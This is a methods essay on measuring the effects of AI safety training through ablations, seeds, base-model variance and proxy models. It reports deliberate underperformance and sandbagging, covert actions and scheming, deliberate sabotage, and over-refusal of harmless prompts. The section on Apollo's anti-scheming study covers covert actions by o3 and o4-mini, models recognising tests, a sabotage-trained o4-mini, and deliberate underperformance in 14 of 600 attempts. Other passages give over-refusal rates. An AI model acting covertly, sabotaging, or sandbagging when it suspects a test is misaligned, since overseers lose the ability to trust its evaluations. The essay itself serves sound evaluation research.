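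Plaut trained four released chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) with direct preference optimization on pairs of recorded attempts at the same task. The preferred attempt was the safer one in safety training and the one that completed more of the task in helpfulness training. The experiment compared models given one kind of training, both kinds in either order, or both at once. Plaut split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing, with a different split for each of three seeds. Two other models graded the attempts from 0 to 3. Each trained model was tested with the grader not used in its training, so it couldn't score well just by matching the preferences it was trained on.

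Averaging Plaut's published scores over the four models and both graders, at the setting that allowed larger changes, gives:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

Plaut measures how much of the safety gain survives with

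persistence = (S→H − H) / (S − H)

where each term is a safety score: S after safety training alone, H after helpfulness training alone, and S→H after safety training followed by helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the later training did no damage, and 0 means that it wiped out the gain. From the table, this is (2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48), or about 0.84. Plaut's own average is also 0.84, with a 95 percent interval from 0.79 to 0.90. The gain survived in all four models.

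The model in the numerator of that formula had two rounds of training, while the model it is compared with had only one round, of helpfulness training. Two rounds of helpfulness training would have made a closer control. The two arms that differ only in the order of training are better matched. Their results were similar, and safety came out ahead in both orders.

One reason may be that the helpfulness training was weak. When applied to the original models, it barely changed average helpfulness (2.21 against 2.22) and lowered Llama's score, so it couldn't be expected to undo much. The original models already tended to act at the first opportunity, so they may have had little room to improve. Plaut is sceptical that weak training explains the result but says it hasn't been ruled out. The finding would be more convincing if it held under helpfulness training that clearly worked on the original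 models.

The average also combines two halves of the experiment that gave different results. Persistence, calculated from the same scores, is about 1.02 in the half that Qwen 3 32B graded and 0.72 in the half that GPT-5 mini graded. The halves differ in training data too, so the cause isn't clear, but the 84 percent estimate is less certain than its interval suggests.

Safety training also reduced helpfulness substantially. Across all the trained models, changes in safety and helpfulness lay close to a downward line that explained 77 percent of the variation. An agent that refuses every task usually gets full marks for safety and none for helpfulness, so some loss is understandable. But GPT-5.1 scored about 2.5 on both, so an agent can do well on both in these tasks. Training on both goals at once didn't produce that behaviour. That arm had only about a fifth to a quarter as many preference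 pairs as the others, and Plaut trained on them three times to compensate.

### What a closer control can remove

Another post-training method has the model list what could go wrong before it answers. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to each of about 30,000 training prompts by listing possible harms, their consequences, and rules for avoiding them, then giving a safe answer. They fine-tuned models on these responses and compared them with models fine-tuned on the original prompts and answers. Some arms then added reinforcement learning, with a reward from an automatic moderation tool.

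TRIDENT, one of their tests, contains requests that would break professional rules in law, medicine or finance. Three other models graded the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training | Gemma 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.12 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.49 | 2.11 | 1.95 |
| InvThink fine-tuning | 2.22 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| Ordinary, then reinforcement learning | 2.17 | 1.87 | 1.62 |
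| InvThink, then reinforcement learning | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.22 |

InvThink did better in every pair, on models from three families. But the error bars come from generating the answers with five seeds, so they don't cover random variation in training.

Most of the improvement over the original models came from ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen 3 8B, fine-tuning accounts for 1.17 points, and InvThink adds 0.37. The InvThink models trained on longer texts, which came from a stronger model, and they use more computation because they write an analysis before answering. Any of these differences might contribute to the 0.37 points, even if thinking about harm in particular doesn't.

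Kim and colleagues tested that last possibility with a much closer control. They rewrote 23,063 training texts so that each listed positive goals where the original had listed harms, and kept the prompts, structure and total number of tokens the same. Then they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on each version with identical settings. Listing harms was the distinctive part of the method, but it made no visible difference. Both models were safe on every TRIDENT request, and neither complied with any request on a second test of harmful prompts. The average harm grade was 1.23 for the version that listed harms and 1.01 for the one that listed goals.

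That doesn't quite show that it has no effect, because both models also refused 98 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. The training answers were all refusals, and both models had learned to refuse nearly everything. They would get the same perfect safety score whatever they wrote beforehand, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. It needs repeating with training data that also contains helpful answers.

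The full method, with reinforcement learning, refused 36 percent of harmless prompts on Qwen 3 8B, or 32 percent when training penalized those refusals. Kim and colleagues didn't run the positive-goals control at the reinforcement learning stage. They report the null result and name the missing experiment as the next step. Until someone runs it, the main comparison supports the claim that the method as a whole works better than ordinary fine-tuning, but not that listing harms is the reason.

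The capability results favour InvThink, but they come from a single seed, and Kim and colleagues call the differences suggestive. On four reasoning benchmarks, Qwen 3 8B averaged 61 percent before training, 56 after ordinary fine-tuning, 61 after InvThink fine-tuning and 63 after the full method. The evidence that the method helps larger models more is mixed. When they used it only as a prompt, its advantage over a plain safety instruction grew with model size in the Gemma family but not in the two Qwen families.

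One of the three graders, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also wrote the training texts and might favour answers in its own style. InvThink still ranked first under each of the other two graders, so such a bias probably doesn't explain the result.

### When a model recognises the test

Even when an experiment's arms are perfectly matched, a safety score can improve because the model has become better at noticing that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research, 2025) describes a study in which this was a central difficulty. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, worked with OpenAI on training against *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer doesn't want. As a stand-in for scheming, the study used covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for the task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing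 scheming in AI models*).

The researchers took two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and taught them to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. The training covered a single type of covert behaviour, and the test had 26 different evaluations. According to the researchers' own post on the study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming*, the results before and after training were:

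| | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions being tested, before | Mentions being tested, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The last two columns count how often a model's written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognises a share w of the test cases. Its measured rate of covert actions is then

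measured rate = w × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model acts covertly in 2 percent of the test cases it recognises as tests and 14 percent of those it doesn't. If it recognises a tenth of the cases, the measured rate is 0.2 + 12.6 = 12.8 percent. If training teaches it to recognise six in ten and changes nothing else, the rate falls to 1.2 + 5.6 = 6.8 percent. The measured rate has almost halved, but the model is still as likely as before to deceive a user who gives it real work.

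A control arm doesn't correct for test recognition if the method itself makes the model better at recognising tests. The treated arm will have more of that ability than the control, so the comparison will correctly measure an effect on the test score, but the score will no longer indicate how the model behaves outside the test.

The table shows how often each model mentioned being tested, which puts a rough limit on how much of the improvement could come from recognising the test. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5 percent of cases. If recognition matters only when the model mentions it, and if both rates cover the same cases, recognition could explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 points by which o3's rate of covert actions fell. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, or about two-thirds. On those assumptions, most of the improvement in o3 is real, but much of the improvement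 in o4-mini might not be. However, a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and nobody knows how often that happens.

The researchers therefore also edited the models' reasoning, removing remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" in some cases and inserting them in others, then let the models continue. The edits changed how often the models acted covertly. This is stronger evidence than the rise in mentions because it shows that the thought influences the action. Removing the remarks also gives some idea of how often a model acts covertly when it takes the situation to be real, which is the rate that matters. However, the method can only remove recognition that the model has put into words, and it makes the model continue from text it didn't write.

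Another comparison comes from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. Mentions of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during that run, so recognition of tests can evidently grow a lot without any training against scheming. But the run was a different experiment with a different amount of training, and it can't show how much o3's recognition would have grown from equally long training on something unrelated. A matched control would train o3 by the same procedure on rules about an unrelated topic, such as formatting, and then count both covert actions and mentions of tests.

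The researchers concluded that part of the reduction is probably due to greater awareness of being tested, but they didn't estimate how much. That seems right. They showed that recognizing a test affects the result, and o3 mentions being tested so rarely that recognition is unlikely to explain its whole reduction, but the evidence isn't enough to measure how much each of the two causes contributed.

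The researchers also looked for misbehavior that a change in test recognition alone might not hide. They trained a version of o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, then applied the anti-scheming training. The training suppressed most of the sabotage, almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, but further probing still found cases. The researchers note that this model wasn't built to resist safety training, so it was not the hardest possible test.

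After the researchers gave the treated o4-mini additional capability training, it did badly on purpose in 14 of 600 attempts at an evaluation where it had never done so before. In many of those attempts, the model reasoned about how a grader would score it and concluded that the developers wanted a low score. The researchers left this analysis out of the paper because they had not checked it thoroughly. One of them, discussing the study online, expected measured misbehaviour to fall to zero over time "by default", as models get better at recognising tests and developers patch the failures they happen to find. If that is correct, a low rate of misbehaviour on a test like this one will become weaker evidence of safety each year.

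### How the experiments compare

The table below compares five of the experiments and gives the closer control from *InvThink* its own row. "Repeat runs" means training the same arm again with another seed, not generating new answers from one trained model.

| Experiment | Matched training compute | Repeat runs | More than one starting model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Yes, 550 billion tokens per arm | No, one model per arm | No |
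| *Alignment Pretraining* | Nearly, 1% more tokens in the arms with added documents | No | No |
| Plaut | For the two orders of training, but not between one round and two | Yes, three seeds | Yes, four |
| Kim and colleagues, main comparison | No, longer training texts for InvThink | No, five seeds for generating answers only | Yes, three |
| Kim and colleagues, positive-goals control | Yes, same number of tokens | No, one run per arm | No |
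| *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming* | No, same model before and after extra training | One before-and-after result per model | Yes, two |

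## Does a result on one base model hold for others?

Half of the comparisons just described used a single base model, and none used more than four. A result from so few models can mislead because the gap between the arms may be partly luck that another training run wouldn't repeat, or because the method may work on those models and do little for others. Running more seeds on the same base model reduces the effect of luck, but doesn't test whether the method works on other models.

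### How much do identically trained models differ?

Measuring how much luck affects a result requires many models that differ only by chance. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a suite that allows this in *DataDecide*. It covers 25 *data recipes*, which are collections of text that differ in sources, filtering or removal of duplicates. For each recipe, they trained models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size.

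In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with the 1-billion-parameter base models, three per data recipe. They gave two copies of each the same safety training with different random seeds, producing 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests 20 times, and another model judged which answers were refusals. A model's *vulnerability* is the share of its answers that were not judged to be refusals.

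The researchers then split the variance in average vulnerability between three sources:

| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a data recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The order of the three sources is uncertain because their intervals overlap, and it also depends on the judge. With a different judge, the base model accounted for 49 percent and the data recipe for 23 percent. On harmless requests, where a refusal is a mistake, the base model accounted for 72 percent. The post-training seed's share varied less, at 28 percent with the other judge and 16 percent on harmless requests. Only the seed's share matters for a within-base ablation of a post-training method, because the arms have the same base model and data recipe.

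Two models can fail equally often but on different requests, so Chang and colleagues also calculated each model's vulnerability on every request and correlated these figures between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per request. The correlation was 0.984 for two copies of one base model with different post-training seeds, 0.811 for base models from two pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for base models with different data recipes. The data recipe therefore has much more influence on how often a model fails than on which requests it fails.

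Reusing the pretraining seed doesn't reproduce the base model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial parameters and data order. Graphics chips don't always perform calculations in the same order, and the reruns began to diverge at the first step. After safety training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that data.

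### What the noise does to an experiment

If we scale the total variance to 100, the three sources contribute 49, 32 and 19. When we subtract one model's score from another's, whatever the two share cancels, and the variance of everything else doubles because each model contributes its own.

| Two single models that share | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A base model | 2 × 19 = 38 | about 6 |
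| A data recipe but not a base model | 2 × (32 + 19) = 102 | about 10 |
| Neither | 2 × (49 + 32 + 19) = 200 | about 14 |

One unit on this scale is about half a percentage point of vulnerability, so the three standard deviations correspond to about 3, 5 and 7 points. (These are points as the judge scored them. It missed many refusals, and after correction the average vulnerability fell from 53 to 28 percent.)

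Suppose a safety method lowers vulnerability by 6 units. In an ablation with one treated copy and one control copy, the effect is about as large as the noise. With five seeds per arm, the noise falls to √(38 / 5), or about 2.8, and the effect is more than twice as large. A comparison between one model with the method and one without it, trained on different data recipes, has noise of 14. More post-training seeds can't fix that comparison, because most of its noise comes from the data and the base model.

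These figures are uncertain because the variance shares are uncertain. If the post-training seed's true share of the variance is 37 percent, five seeds per arm leave noise of 3.8, and getting below 3 takes nine seeds per arm.

The calculation also assumes that the effects are additive, meaning that a seed or a base model moves the score by the same amount whatever else is in the recipe. All the models have 1 billion parameters, the same architecture and the same post-training method. Released models differ in all these respects, so 14 is probably too low for two real products. Some of the difference between products is also due to confounding rather than chance, and averaging over more models won't remove that part.

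Chang and colleagues tested how often the noise changes which of two data recipes looks less vulnerable. When they compared one model from each recipe, the result was the opposite of the one from all six models per recipe in 23.4 percent of comparisons.

An ablation of pretraining data has more noise than one of post-training because its arms can't share a finished base model. With one pretraining run per arm, the noise is 10 rather than 6. Adding post-training seeds helps only a little, because the two base models alone contribute √(2 × 32) = 8. On these figures, getting the noise below 3 would take 12 pretraining runs per arm. *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* had one pretraining run per arm, so differences of a few points in them could be due to chance.

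The correlations matter for a paired comparison. If both models' scores vary equally from request to request, with variance s² and correlation r, the difference has variance

2s²(1 − r)

The value of 1 − r is 0.016 for copies of one base model and 0.189 for two pretraining runs on the same data, about 12 times as much. A researcher who compares models from two pretraining runs would therefore need about 12 times as many requests for the same precision, ignoring the randomness in each answer. This is the best case for an ablation, because a safety method that changes which requests a model fails on would lower the correlation between the arms.

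### Methods that work on some models only

Chang and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, so their study has no control arm. It measures how much safety varies between models, but not how much a safety method's effect varies. If a method adds 6 points on every base model, it doesn't matter that some start at 50 and others at 70, because subtracting the control arm's score removes the starting point. But a method could also add 12 points on one base model and nothing on another, and averaging over more seeds on the first would not reveal that difference.

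The best-known example of an effect that varies by base model comes from mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train ten models on mathematics problems. They compared the usual method, rewarding correct answers, with rewarding answers at random and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on a standard test rose by 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers, 24.1 with rewards for wrong answers and 21.4 with random rewards. On Llama and OLMo models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers usually didn't improve accuracy, and sometimes it fell.

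The result is partly explained by what Qwen had learned in pretraining. It wrote Python code while reasoning in 65 percent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training with any of the odd rewards, the share of answers with code rose to around 90 percent or more. According to the 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues, the training algorithm has a bias in its *clipping* step, which limits how far each update can move the model. This bias can strengthen behaviors the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information.

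More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain, though. The figures imply an accuracy of 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4 percent before training. If the share of answers with code rose to 90 percent and each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, accuracy would rise by about 8 points to 57.6 percent, but random rewards raised it by 21 points.

Even a flawless ablation on Qwen alone could have misled its readers. Suppose a researcher invents a new reward, compares training on it with no training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and finds a gain of 20 points over many seeds. The gain is real, but rewarding answers at random would have worked as well, and the new reward may be useless on Llama. Shao and colleagues tried two published training methods on several model families and found that both consistently helped Qwen but often failed to help other models.

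The closest safety equivalent is in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the experiment that varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the version that ended on web text and the version that ended on safety text scored within about a point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. Both then had the same preference optimization on general-purpose data. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web-text version and 24.0 points in the safety-text version. The measured effect of this step on safety was therefore a third larger on one base model than on the other, and the tests run before it did not reveal that the models would respond differently.

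The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three seeds. But those seeds cover only post-training, and each version came from a single run of the final pretraining stage, so some of the gap could be chance variation in that run. This is less likely because the four versions that ended on other kinds of text, such as mathematics, had little or no protection, and because the effect reappeared in a second model family. The effect almost vanished when the same 500 million tokens came after about 4 trillion others, so released models may be less sensitive to their last few documents.

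Sometimes a method does little on a second model because there is little to fix. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on bad security advice that the prompts presented as educational. GPT-4.1 then misbehaved on unrelated questions if they contained a cue from the training. Training it on its own answers instead of another model's eliminated the problem. Qwen3-32B hardly had the problem, so the same remedy could remove only a little. This doesn't show that the remedy fails on Qwen, but a developer who uses Qwen would gain almost nothing from it in this setting.

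Reporting effects as a share of the original problem would deal with that case, but not with every case. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) tested a form of *inoculation*, which ties bad behaviour to a cue in the training prompts. In one experiment, it reduced the rate at which bad behaviour leaked out of its intended setting from 29.8 to 17.7 percent on a Qwen model, but only from 14.9 to 14.7 percent on an OLMo model. As a share of the original leakage, the method removed two-fifths on Qwen and almost none on OLMo.

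Chance can easily look like a real difference between base models, because comparing two effects involves four noisy models instead of two. With one treated copy and one control copy of each base model, the difference between the effects has a variance of 4 × 19 = 76 on the earlier scale, or a standard deviation of 8.7. Measured effects of 12 on one base and 4 on the other would therefore not be surprising even if the method worked equally well on both. Using five seeds in each of the four arms reduces the standard deviation to 3.9.

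Claims that effects differ between base models aren't always well supported. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several efficient fine-tuning methods on several base models and reports "clear method-by-model heterogeneity" in how they changed safety. But only one of the pairwise differences was statistically significant, so chance could account for much of the pattern. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found such variation across 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, where harmfulness scores differed between random seeds even with identical data and settings.

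### Several base models or several seeds?

A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating an experiment on one base model and spreading it over several. Let B be the number of base models and n the number of seeds per arm on each. V is the variance of the method's true effect from one base model to another. If the base models are a random sample of those the researcher cares about, and the seed noise is 19 on each, the estimated average effect has variance

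V / B + (2 × 19) / (B × n)

The second term depends only on B × n, the total number of runs per arm. The first term depends only on the number of base models, so extra seeds never reduce it. Suppose that the budget allows ten runs per arm:

| Design | Noise if the effect is the same everywhere | Noise if the effect varies with a standard deviation of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One base model, ten seeds | 1.9 | 5.4 |
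| Five base models, two seeds each | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Ten base models, one seed each | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Spreading the runs across several base models doesn't add noise when the effect is constant, and it more than halves the noise when the effect varies this much. Using several base models is therefore better than using several seeds for estimating an average effect across models, as long as the base models already exist. For post-training methods they usually do, since many developers release their base models.

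The base models should come from different families. Shao and colleagues found that models within a family mostly respond alike, so testing a small and a large Qwen model gives less information about other families than testing a Qwen model and an OLMo model.

Chang and colleagues ran into the same trade-off when they estimated the average vulnerability for a data recipe. Two base models with one post-training seed each had a standard error of 2.43 points, and one base model with four seeds had 2.93, despite needing twice as many post-training runs. (The two intervals overlap, so the ranking isn't certain.)

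Running more seeds is more useful than testing more base models for a developer who wants to know whether a method works on one particular base model. V doesn't matter in this case, because the developer isn't generalising to other models. Each run on another company's model also leaves one fewer run for the model the developer wants to know about.

Some repetition is also needed to tell whether the effect varies between base models. With one seed per arm on each of ten base models, the estimated effects would have a spread of about 6 from chance alone. Two or more seeds on each base would let the researcher measure this chance variation and check whether the observed spread is larger than chance would explain.

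If the intervention changes the pretraining data, each additional base model needs its own pretraining run. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 hours of chip time to pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters and about 30 to post-train it. A standard result from survey sampling gives the number of post-training seeds per pretraining run that buys the most precision for the money:

n = √[(745 / 30) × (19 / 32)] ≈ 3.8

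Using four seeds per pretraining run instead of one would reach a given precision with about a fifth less chip time. Beyond four seeds, chip time is better used for another pretraining run.

Even a precise estimate of the average effect may not predict the effect on an untested base model well. With ten base models, one seed each and an effect that varies across base models with a standard deviation of 5, the average is uncertain by 2.5. A prediction for an eleventh base model is uncertain by √(25 + 6.3), or 5.6, because the effect on that model may differ from the average. If the average effect were 6, the method might well do nothing for the eleventh model.

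### From small models to large ones

The base model that matters most is often too large to experiment on, so researchers test a method on a small *proxy model* and assume the result holds at full size. In one success cited by König and colleagues, a developer accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxies trained with a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions work best for the average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow. They fail more often when something besides size also changes, such as the mix of training data.

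In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues test whether results from small models can be used to predict which of two data recipes will give the better large model. The recipe that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fitting a trend through several model sizes did no better for the same amount of compute.

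How well small models predicted the winner depended heavily on the benchmark. Tiny models were enough for easy science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only models close to full size predicted the winner better than guessing would. On some benchmarks, predictions improved when they used the probability a small model gave to the correct answer instead of whether it got the question right. That probability can rise long before the model starts choosing the correct answer. The same might hold for refusals, but all ten main benchmarks test knowledge, reading or common sense, not safety.

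Picking the better recipe in about 80 percent of pairs also doesn't show how much worse the wrong picks are. They might all be near-ties, or they might include a recipe that is 5 points worse. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reanalysed the DataDecide results to examine this and found that the share of correct pairwise choices never guaranteed that the chosen recipe would come within one point of the best.

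Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, identify a reason small experiments pick the wrong data. Researchers usually train every small model with the same settings, but a developer will tune the full-sized model's settings to its data. When Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, a slight increase in the learning rate changed which version produced the better model.

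A formula for a single training step gives the intuition. Let η be the learning rate, g the direction in which the training error rises fastest, and g* the same direction for the test error. Then

change in test error ≈ −η (g* · g) + ½ η² (gᵀHg)

The first term is the benefit of the step, which is large when the training data and the test push the model in the same direction. The second term is the harm from stepping too far, and H in it describes how the test error curves. This term scales with the square of the learning rate η, so it hardly matters when η is low and can dominate when η is high.

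Suppose dataset X has g* · g = 3 and gᵀHg = 40, and dataset Y has 2 and 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, X lowers the error by 0.028 and Y by about 0.02, so X looks better. At 0.1, X lowers it by 0.10 and Y by 0.15, so Y looks better.

The proposed remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term decides the ranking. Wang and colleagues tested this with 23 data recipes, comparing the proxies' ranking with that of larger models tuned separately for each recipe. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 for all three proxy architectures at low ones.

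That is a large improvement for a simple change, and it is based on more than 20,000 training runs. However, the larger models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the experiments measured prediction error and general ability. The mathematical proof covers only a simplified kind of network. It's also unclear whether using a very low learning rate would help with safety. A model trained this way learns little, so it may not refuse anything yet, which would leave no behaviour to compare. And even with a correct ranking of methods, a developer wouldn't know how many points the best one will add.

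*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives direct evidence on whether safety methods transfer between models. AI agents searched for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised requests. They trained open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes per method on one chip. For each failure, the researchers then applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The improvement carried over on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The larger models also did better than before in nearly all of the simulated conversations used as a separate test.

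Transfer across these sizes is evidently possible for ten different failures. The result may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each method partly by its score on that same unseen benchmark, though not by its results in the simulated conversations. The 4.7-fold difference in size is also much smaller than the step to a leading commercial model. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself before the extra training, not with a control trained on neutral data, so it's unclear how much of what carried over is specific to each method.

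## What happens when both designs are applied to the same question?

No one seems to have used both designs to estimate the effect of the same safety method. *Alignment Pretraining* compared its treated model with both a control and a released OLMo model, but a comparison with one outside model isn't a regression. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used only the regression design. It related design choices to performance across 92 open pretrained models and found that web data was associated with lower truthfulness. An ablation that varied only the amount of web data could show whether that data is responsible.

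The best evidence on how the two designs compare comes from questions outside language model safety. Researchers have used both to estimate how much algorithmic improvements have reduced the compute needed to train a language model. Long before that, an economist used both to evaluate a job-training programme.

### What the regression found

Both sides of the dispute over algorithms measure progress as a *compute-equivalent gain*. If an old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 4.

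Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. The measure of performance was the *loss*, a model's average error in predicting text, on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection. In slightly simplified notation, they fitted

L = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the date in years. The exponents α and β describe how quickly the loss falls as models and datasets grow, and A and B are constants. The parameters a and b represent algorithmic progress. If b is 0.7, training on a given number of tokens has the same effect as training on about twice as many the year before, because e^0.7 is about 2.

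On this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The first version of the paper gave a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, and the published version widened it to 2 to 22 months, even though that is only a 90 percent interval. Halving every seven and a half months from 2014 to 2023 makes 14.4 halvings, and 2^14.4 is roughly 22,000. (Other researchers often quote the 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.)

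Ho and colleagues themselves called this extrapolation naive, and they observed no gain as large as 10,000 in their data. The total is also extremely sensitive to the halving time, since halving once a year over the same period would give only 2⁹, or 512.

No variable in the equation represents a particular invention. Anything that improved steadily over time contributes to a and b, including cleaner training data, which Ho and colleagues say they can't separate from better algorithms. They add that developers enlarged their models and improved their algorithms over the same years, which makes the two effects hard to distinguish, and they recommend experiments to measure specific innovations.

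### What the ablations found

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran controlled ablations on a small model with 3.6 million parameters. The model was a *transformer*, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

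| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A modern optimizer (AdamW) instead of a basic one | 1.67 |
| A newer way of telling the model where each token stands | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer) | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Researchers usually combine such figures by multiplying them. If one change doubles training efficiency and another triples it, the two together should make training six times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by undoing four changes at once, to get something like the 2017 transformer. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold.

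The result was similar when the starting point was an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the transformer. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain of the complete modern transformer was 7.9. These measured figures come from trends fitted across model sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the earlier comparison and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for this one, so the exact shortfall is uncertain, but in each case the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

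Their explanation is that an old component can do worse inside a modern model than it did in the model it was designed for. Ablations that swap in one old part at a time then overstate each modern part's contribution. When two safety methods overlap, removing one at a time understates the contribution of each. A developer who adds up published single-method ablations to predict the safety of a full recipe could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

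For innovations that were too hard to test at this size, Gundlach and colleagues used factors estimated in other studies: about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The product of these three factors and 7.9 is 75.8. The regression's estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

### Gains that grow with scale

The missing factor could be an error in the regression, but it could also be real progress that tiny models don't show. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They then fitted curves to the part of the loss that more training can remove:

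transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. Because the transformer's loss falls faster, its advantage has no single value. Solving for the compute at which the two reach the same loss gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. On the fitted curves, the gain was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one. Undoing the post-2017 changes hardly altered the slope, so their benefit seems to stay about the same at every size tested.

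A second gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan scaling, an influential rule from 2020, put most additional compute into parameters. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases parameters and data roughly in step. The gain from switching is calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and the calculation assumes that the newer rule is correct and that developers had been following the older one. For many models, nobody knows whether they had.

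Extending the reconstruction to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable 2023 model, gives a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, a 3.7-fold gain from the new division of compute and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else. Together they multiply to about 3,360. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88 percent of the total in logarithmic terms.

| Estimate | Gain | Compute at which it applies |
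| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, tested changes combined | 7.9 | About 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| The same, with estimates from other studies | 75.8 | Small scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 3,360 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, extrapolated | 22,000 | The same gain at every scale |

The last two rows are within a factor of 6.5 of each other, but this apparent agreement depends on the 3,360, which is much less certain than the 7.9. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the regression's estimate, so the experiments can't rule it out.

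The slopes could also be wrong for reasons the fit doesn't reveal. Researchers have spent years learning to tune transformers at different sizes and have published little on doing the same for LSTMs. If the larger LSTMs were poorly tuned, the transformer's growing advantage would partly reflect better tuning. In Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the regression study, criticises an earlier version of the experiments for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The revised version still relies on a long extrapolation.

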